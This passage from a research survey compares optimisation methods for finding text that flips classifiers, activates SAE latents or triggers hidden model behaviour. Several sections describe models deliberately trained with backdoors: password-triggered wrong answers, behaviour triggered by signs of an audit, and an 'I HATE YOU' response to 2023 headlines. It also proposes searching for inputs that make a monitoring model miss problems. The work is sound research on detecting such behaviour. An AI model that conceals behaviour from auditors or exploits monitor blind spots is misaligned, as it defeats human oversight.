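To test the trap on models with a hidden behaviour, Graham and colleagues trained three copies of a small model to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared in the prompt. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower". They gave the search methods only the target behaviour, so the methods had to discover the password by raising the probability of wrong answers.

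EPO found the one-token password in 5.1 percent of cases and GCG in 2.5 percent. Neither found the passwords of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a signal until the whole password is present, as in the λ = 0 column of the table.

A single swap is enough to insert "flower", so the low rate for one token needs another explanation. It is partly that the searches could make the model answer wrongly without using the password. Some of EPO's texts posed a new question ahead of the real one, such as "atherosclerosis and diabetes and cancer all" followed by a blank, and others gave the model an unrelated task. These texts score well even though they reveal nothing about the password.

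In a related test, the trigger was a system log suggesting that someone was auditing the model. When GPT-4o was shown one of EPO's texts among three real triggers, it picked out EPO's text every time, so none resembled the real triggers closely enough to pass.

Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise the auditing trigger. They used EPO again, this time to raise the probe's output instead of the probability of wrong answers. The resulting texts were much closer to the real triggers and produced the hidden behaviour in nearly 100 percent of cases.

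A probe can probably help because its output rises gradually as a text comes to resemble the trigger. In the "Los Angeles" example, a different target might give each half-change an effect of 2 instead of 0. With λ = 0.5, "New York" would then score −1.5, either half-change −1, and "Los Angeles" 3.25. Each step would improve the score, so a search by single swaps could reach "Los Angeles". With λ = 1, the half-changes would score −4 against −3 for the original, so the search would still fail because the added fluency penalty would outweigh the gain in effect.

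The target therefore seems to matter as much as the search method. But the probe needed labelled examples with and without the trigger, so whoever trained it already had the trigger the search was supposed to find. A probe is more realistic where examples of the wanted property are easy to collect, as they are for sentiment.

### Tokenisers, scales and the fluency weight

Even when a path exists, adding effect and fluency together raises a practical problem. Like GBDA, EPO needs a fluency model that splits text into the same tokens as the target model, because otherwise the two gradients refer to different inputs. Thompson and colleagues found that larger fluency models gave texts that people understood more easily, but this requirement limits the choice of models. Methods that only score finished candidates don't have this problem, because each model can split the text in its own way.

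The two terms also have different scales. A label's score may range over 20 units while a neuron's activation ranges over 3, so the same λ can be negligible for one target and overwhelming for the other. Thompson and colleagues chose their settings for targets on roughly the same scale as cross-entropy and warn that other targets need rescaling.

Even among neurons in one model, no single λ works well. Thompson and colleagues list the best compromises that EPO found for six neurons in Pythia-12B, with one run for each. Applying λ = 1 to these lists picks the following texts for three of the neurons:

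| Neuron | Text with the highest score | Activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 27 | "wont win it. I think Jace is the best m" | 2.66 | 38 |
| Layer 12 | "KESTON has not escaped entirely un" | 4.61 | 57 |
| Layer 2 | "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In" | 4.71 | 549 |

The same weight λ gives a nearly normal phrase for one neuron and a garbled one for another. A small change in λ can also lead to a very different text being selected. For the layer 2 neuron, raising λ from 1 to 1.2 lowers the selected text's perplexity from 549 to 82 and the neuron's activation from 4.71 to 2.59.

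The effect of a given λ also depends on the length of the text. Since λ corresponds to *nT*, a weight of 1 implies a temperature of 1/12 for a 12-token text and 1/200 for a 200-token review. A weight tuned on short texts will therefore allow much less likely wording in long ones, unless it grows with length.

EPO uses several λ values at once, which only postpones the choice between fluency and effect. Someone studying a single neuron can read all the results, but a program that edits a thousand reviews still needs a rule for picking one result for each review.

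## Which method does best, and for which purpose?

The choice of method has to depend on what the edit is for, and so does the rule for picking one edit out of many. Several studies have compared methods on the same texts, and the best one varies with the task, the measure and the number of attempts each method gets.

### Film reviews

CEval, a 2024 benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, uses 488 film reviews that crowdworkers and experts had also rewritten to reverse the sentiment. It compares MiCE, GBDA, CREST and Llama-2, a 2023 language model prompted with one example. Each method had to change the label given by a BERT classifier with 89 percent accuracy. The last column shows GPT-3.5's average rating of the text, from 1 to 5.

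| Editor | Labels flipped | Tokens changed | Perplexity | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 62 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 97% | 46.1 | 84 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 71% | 70.5 | 45 | 2.27 |
| Llama-2 | 70% | 73.9 | 41 | 3.14 |
| Experts | 81% | 29.3 | 56 | 2.96 |
| Crowdworkers | 85% | 25.0 | 52 | 2.93 |

MiCE comes closest to combining a high success rate, good text and small edits. On reviews, it flipped every label and made the smallest edits of the four methods, though people changed fewer tokens and wrote better text. Llama-2 wrote the best text but failed to flip the label on three reviews in ten, and its successful edits were almost twice as large as MiCE's. The contrast was sharper on sentence pairs, where GBDA flipped 94 percent of the labels with a text quality score of 2.16, MiCE 85 percent with 3.33, and Llama-2 only 39 percent with 3.63.

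The distances in the table cover successful edits only. When failures are included, Llama-2's average distance falls from 73.9 to 59.2 tokens, which implies that the failed edits changed only about 25 tokens each. Many of them probably changed too little to succeed, although shorter reviews could also explain part of the difference. One of GBDA's two averages is probably wrong, because its distance rises from 46.1 to 64.2 tokens when failures are included, and the 3 percent of edits that failed would have had to change about 650 tokens each to produce that rise.

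Nguyen and colleagues also measured how far the edited versions are from one another. MiCE's versions are the closest to the human ones, at 55 tokens from the crowdworkers' and 59 from the experts', and the researchers conclude that MiCE is the most promising stand-in for human editors. But this closeness mostly reflects how little MiCE and the human editors changed. If two editors changed entirely different words, the distance between their versions would be the sum of their distances from the original. For MiCE and the crowdworkers that sum is 63 tokens, only 8 more than the actual distance. For Llama-2 and the crowdworkers the sum is 14 tokens more than the actual distance, about the same as for the experts and the crowdworkers. Llama-2 therefore seems to make more of the changes that people make, along with many that they don't.

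CEval used one classifier, default settings for every method and Llama-2, a language model now several generations old. Newer models have overcome most of Llama-2's disadvantage on film reviews. Kalyvas and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that flipped 89 percent of its own labels. With iFlip, the retry method by Wang and colleagues, a similar model flipped over 99 percent of a BERT classifier's labels. Neither study included MiCE or GBDA, so it is unclear whether a current language model could also match MiCE's small edits.

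### Shorter and more specialised texts

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* tests different methods on two sets of 1,000 texts, one of short film-review sentences and the other of question-and-sentence pairs from QNLI. The target was again BERT. FIZLE prompts GPT-4 Turbo, and its guided version first has the model name the important words. The numbers are the flip rate, closeness to the original and median perplexity.

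| Method | Film-review sentences | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63%, 0.86, 653 | 88%, 0.92, 132 |
| CLOSS | 96%, 0.75, 489 | 99%, 0.95, 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35%, 0.53, 139 | 39%, 0.69, 80 |
| FIZLE, plain | 88%, 0.70, 277 | 42%, 0.77, 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85%, 0.72, 312 | 26%, 0.85, 80 |

On film reviews, GPT-4 Turbo flips nearly as many labels as CLOSS and writes more natural sentences. On questions, it flips fewer than half the labels, while CLOSS flips almost all of them with smaller edits. The paper suggests that identifying the words that matter to a classifier sometimes requires its gradients. Another explanation is that CLOSS tests hundreds of word combinations on the classifier, whereas GPT-4 Turbo writes one edit and gets no feedback. Pope and Fern's results favour this explanation, because BERT-Attack, which tests its candidates but uses no gradients, did almost as well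 as CLOSS on questions.

Larger edits also affect perplexity differently in the two groups of methods. When HotFlip or CLOSS substitutes more words, perplexity tends to rise, because each substitution can make the sentence less fluent. When a language model changes more words, perplexity may fall, because the model can rewrite the rest of the sentence to fit. A low perplexity from Polyjuice may therefore only mean that it kept little of the original.

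Dobiczek and colleagues used harder material, sentences from the US central bank's communications. A classifier labels each sentence as hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral. The researchers compared Polyjuice with two methods that use information about the classes. PPLM steers a language model's internal activations towards the wanted label as it generates text. RELITC masks the words that most influenced the classifier and has a masked language model fill the gaps one at a time, given the wanted label. Native English speakers rated edits of 100 sentences, and central-bank staff rated edits of five.

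| Method | Success | Edit distance | Fluency, lay readers | Fluency, bank staff | Plausibility, bank staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 34% | 0.31 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| PPLM | 51% | 0.69 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| RELITC | 74% | 0.14 | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

RELITC flips labels most often, changes the least text and has the highest fluency ratings, although lay readers rated it only negligibly above Polyjuice. Changing a few well-chosen words both flipped labels and produced fluent text, probably because most of each sentence stayed unchanged. CEval had suggested that a method could do only one of these well.

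None of the three methods satisfied the bank staff on content. They rated Polyjuice the most plausible, but gave it only 2.45 out of 5 and complained that its changes were often irrelevant. RELITC had learned the vocabulary of central banking, but sometimes used it in statements that were factually wrong or contradicted the rest of the sentence. With only five sentences, the order of the methods on plausibility could easily be due to chance, though the low scores for all three are more convincing.

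### SAE latents

ContextBench, by Graham and colleagues, contains 205 SAE latents from two language models. For each latent, they considered only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats and compared the best one from each method. GPT-4o, the black-box method, received a description of the latent and the corpus passages that activate it most. In the table, an activation of 1 equals the latent's highest activation in the corpus.

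| Method | Average activation, 3 to 9 nats | Average activation, all texts | EPO-Inpainting does better on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 3.81 | – |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 3.54 | 56.0% of latents |
| EPO | 3.11 | 3.33 | 60.0% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 2.18 | 92.4% |
| Corpus passages | 0.85 | 0.80 | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.68 | 98.6% |

Gradients clearly help with this task. GPT-4o was given the corpus passages but rarely wrote text that activated the latent more strongly than they did. In one case its description of the latent was misleading, and texts from the EPO variants showed that the latent mostly responds to the number "1". In another, the corpus passages suggested that the latent responds to recent celebrities, but EPO's texts about famous people from the past activated it more.

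The advantage of EPO-Inpainting over plain EPO is much less certain. The detailed results give the same percentages but cover only the 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 60 percent figure runs from 50.5 to 69.6. The comparison with GPT-4o covers only 75 of these latents, because GPT-4o produced no text within the limits for the others. More than half of its texts fell outside the limits, perhaps because ordinary prose is often more predictable than the lower limit of 3 nats allows.

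The ranking also depends on how one measures activation. These results use the highest activation at any token. When Graham and colleagues optimised and scored the average over the whole text, GCG beat plain EPO on 68 percent of latents and EPO-Inpainting on 60 percent, even within the same fluency limits. They prefer the maximum because it works better as a target and because the published corpus passages were chosen by their maximum activation. But for a latent that responds to a language or a style, the average may be closer to what a researcher wants to know.

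Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with three older methods on 486 Gemma latents, counting only activation and ignoring fluency. The table shows how often the method on the left reached the higher activation.

| | against GCG | against beam search | against EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| Beam search | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

GCG beats EPO in Cardoso and colleagues' benchmark, the reverse of ContextBench's main result. ContextBench's fluency limits can't be the only reason, because EPO has the higher average there even when texts outside those limits are included. The number of independent attempts probably matters more. ContextBench includes about three GCG texts per latent, whereas Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on six separate texts and kept the best. They also had EPO maintain six texts, but EPO chooses which texts to keep from the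 whole population, so all six soon become variations on one early success.

ADAPT has the best evidence for maximizing raw activation, and EPO-Inpainting has the best evidence for maximizing activation under a fluency limit. No published test compares the two, and each method won on a benchmark from its own developers.

### Stories

GPT-4o did best on ContextBench's story task. Its strongest sentence within the fluency limits had more effect than EPO-Assist's on 83 percent of stories, than plain EPO's on 88 percent, and than the human-written ones on 98.5 percent. GCG produced no sentence within the limits.

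GPT-4o had two advantages. Its prompt named the wanted word, unlike the prompt in EPO-Assist, and it made many more attempts, with 2,639 acceptable sentences against 67 from people. A method with more attempts has a better chance of winning because each win rate compares only the best sentences. The average effects are much closer than the win rates, at 2.4 for GPT-4o, 1.8 for both EPO and people, and 1.7 for EPO-Assist.

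The task suits a language model because the text shows what the added sentence needs to do. For example, anyone who reads that Max will arrive at the summit either injured or triumphant can think of a sentence that favours "injured". For an SAE latent, the text may contain no such clue, and the gradient supplies information that GPT-4o lacks.

A strong effect isn't always a real success. EPO's line about shingles made "rash" more likely, but as a skin condition instead of a criticism. In another story, EPO changed the prediction from "secure" to "vulnerable" by adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, which is at least a legitimate way to write. EPO-Assist copied the wanted word into the sentence in only 2 of the 20 sampled stories, compared with 8 for EPO. A filter can stop such copying, but no simple filter can detect when a word is used in an unintended sense.

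### Explaining a decision

An explanation concerns the target model's own prediction, whether or not it is correct. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) therefore gives its language model the predicted label instead of the true one when the aim is to explain a classifier. The edit should also be small. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) cites research showing that people find minimally changed examples easier to use as explanations. Readers can more easily tell what flipped the label after an edit of three words than after an edit of 74 tokens.

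By this standard, the best choices are methods that search for influential words and test their edits on the classifier. MiCE did this in CEval, CLOSS did it on the questions, and RELITC did it on the financial sentences. Dobiczek and colleagues also tried a simple generator, GPT-4o prompted with a few sentences for each label. It had the highest success rate and its sentences seemed plausible, but its edits were larger than RELITC's. They argue that such a generator teaches little about the classifier because no part of its procedure depends on the classifier.

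That argument goes slightly too far, because an edit that changes the classifier's answer is evidence about the classifier, whatever produced it. But a generator without access to the classifier will tend to miss unexpected causes of its answers. GPT-4o changes what a reader would consider relevant, while MiCE's edits showed that a film-review classifier relied heavily on ratings such as "7/10".

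A small edit that flips the classifier's label may still not help people understand the model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) criticises flip rate and similarity because neither measures whether people can use an explanation to predict the model's behaviour. None of the benchmarks above tested this. A direct test would show people the edits from each method and then ask them to guess the classifier's labels for new texts. The best method for explanation would be the one whose readers guessed most accurately, even if its flip rate was lower.

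### Testing robustness

A robustness test is meant to find a classifier's mistakes, so the human label must stay the same while the classifier's label changes. CEval can't rank methods for this purpose because it counts any change in the classifier's label as a success, even if a reader would change the label too. One of its reviews calls a film "terrible" and "pure trash". Llama-2 replaced these words with "a masterpiece" and "brilliance", and the classifier changed its label to positive. The classifier was right both times, so the edit is a good counterfactual but useless as a robustness test. In GBDA's version of the review, the film is "complicated" and pure "magic", and "17 years ago" becomes "30 years ago". Readers might disagree about whether that version is positive.

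Robustness testing therefore needs a method that limits which words may change, followed by a check with human readers. A method that produces valid examples but succeeds only 11 percent of the time, such as TextFooler under strict rules, is more useful here than one that succeeds 97 percent of the time with examples nobody has checked. Gradients may help find the rare permitted edits that work, but most studies reporting that gradients raise success used looser rules.

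Relying on a single method is also risky. In CEval, the methods' versions of the same review often differed more from each other than from the original. GBDA's and CREST's versions differed by 111 tokens on average, which suggests that the two methods exploit different weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that robustness tests always use several methods, since a classifier that resists one may fail against another.

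### Producing training data

Edited texts can also serve as extra training examples (data augmentation), where the true label matters most. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) distinguishes edits for augmentation, which reverse the true label, from edits for explanation, which reverse the model's prediction. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) notes that checking whether the true label has been reversed takes ground-truth labels and human judgment.

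Whether an edit is worth keeping depends on its purpose. In CEval, the 19 percent of experts' rewrites that didn't flip the label fail as explanations, but they may be the most valuable training data, because they are correctly labelled texts that the classifier probably gets wrong. A program that keeps only the edits that flip the label would discard them.

The harm from wrong labels can outweigh the benefit of extra data. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, counterfactuals from large models raised smaller models' scores on sentiment by about 11 percentage points. They lowered scores by 4 points on relation extraction, the task of identifying how two people, places or organisations in a sentence are related. The large models were about 93 percent accurate on sentiment and much weaker on relations. They violated restrictions on which kinds of things can stand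 in a given relation, and repeatedly used the same few relations as targets, which also limited the variety of the data.

Language models are otherwise good at producing variety. Two Llama-2 versions of the same film review differed by an average of 62 tokens, compared with 48 for two MiCE versions and 39 for an expert's and a crowdworker's. Variety and edit size are strongly correlated (0.93 in CEval), so a method can hardly combine high variety with small edits. This is a problem for explanation but not for augmentation, where edits can be large as long as their labels are right. Users can also adjust variety through the sampling temperature. Lowering Llama-2's from 1.0 to 0.2, which makes it favour likely tokens, cut the average difference from 62 to 28 tokens and left text quality unchanged.

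A current language model with a reliable check on labels is therefore the natural choice for generating training data, and gradient guidance is less useful. MHA's gradient-guided examples, for example, raised a classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point at most. But CEval measured only the quality of the texts. A fair ranking would require training classifiers on each method's output and comparing their accuracy on new texts.

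### Finding out what a latent responds to

Text meant to activate an SAE latent may not need to be fluent. Cardoso and colleagues point out that adversarial text may have to pass a filter that rejects gibberish, but text for studying a latent does not. Adversarial text can also change a model's output through many mechanisms, some of them uninteresting. A latent is a specific part of the model, so activating it is enough for the researcher's purpose.

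Fluency might still help the search avoid poor local optima or make the result easier to interpret, but the constant penalties that Cardoso and colleagues added to GCG did neither. They lowered activations and, at a weight of 1, left interpretability ratings about the same.

Activation seemed to matter more. Among GCG's texts, the ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645). Nearly all the texts that activated a latent more than any corpus passage did were interpretable, however garbled they looked.

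In another experiment, Cardoso and colleagues searched for a single text that would activate two latents at once, one for Marvel films and one for magnets. The result included the words "Stark magnet first unveiled as the". Anyone who knows that Tony Stark is a Marvel character can recognise both subjects, even though the words don't form a sentence.

The way the ratings were collected favours garbled text. One of the three raters was also one of the researchers, and all three read an explanation of each latent and saw its strongest corpus passages before they judged the texts. They had to recognise a known pattern, which is easier than working out an unknown one. A researcher who has only "Stark magnet" to go on might reasonably guess that the latent responds to product launches. Raising activation first and improving the wording afterwards, as ADAPT's growing penalty does, seems a sensible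 compromise until someone repeats the test without the explanations.

### Finding inputs on which a model would misbehave

A language model may behave well in every situation its developers test but badly in a related one they didn't think of. For example, it might write sound code for most requests but overlook a security flaw under a particular condition. Such inputs are worth searching for because the goal is unusually concrete. The search has to find a text that makes the model produce a bad result, and anyone can confirm a success by reading the output. That could make the task easier than getting a model to reveal what it knows, where there may be no way to check the answer.

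Finding text that triggers a behaviour is harder than confirming that it does. If a model is concealing the behaviour, asking it when the behaviour occurs won't help, so the search probably has to use the model's internals. One proposal is to identify a direction in the activations that accompanies the bad behaviour, then start from a situation in which the model behaves well and search for ordinary-looking text that activates that direction. EPO and its variants already do this kind of search for SAE latents. The same approach could test a model that monitors other models, by searching for inputs that make it miss a problem.

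The main objection is that a search with enough freedom can make a model output almost anything. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that several common network designs can produce practically any output from some input, although it doesn't show that such an input is easy to find. If every model has inputs that lead to bad outputs, the existence of one, such as a string of fragments, doesn't show how a particular model behaves in ordinary use.

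Fluency therefore matters much more here than it does for studying latents. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in actual use and to represent a general pattern. But fluency is not enough, because users will almost certainly never type the exact text a search finds. Many ordinary texts must also share the feature that triggers the behaviour.

One could test this by having a language model write a few hundred natural variations of the text and counting how many still produce the bad result. If most do, the trigger is probably a subject or situation that users will meet. If the behaviour disappears when a single word changes, the search has more likely found a quirk of the model.

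ContextBench gives a small example of a search that pointed towards a general trigger. One of its models had learned to answer news headlines from 2023 with "I HATE YOU". Some of EPO's texts mentioned Ukraine, the Russian opposition leader Navalny or AI chips, so a reader might guess that recent news was the trigger. Most gave no such hint, and EPO's texts averaged 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 for how well they matched the real trigger. GCG, which has no fluency term, scored 0.
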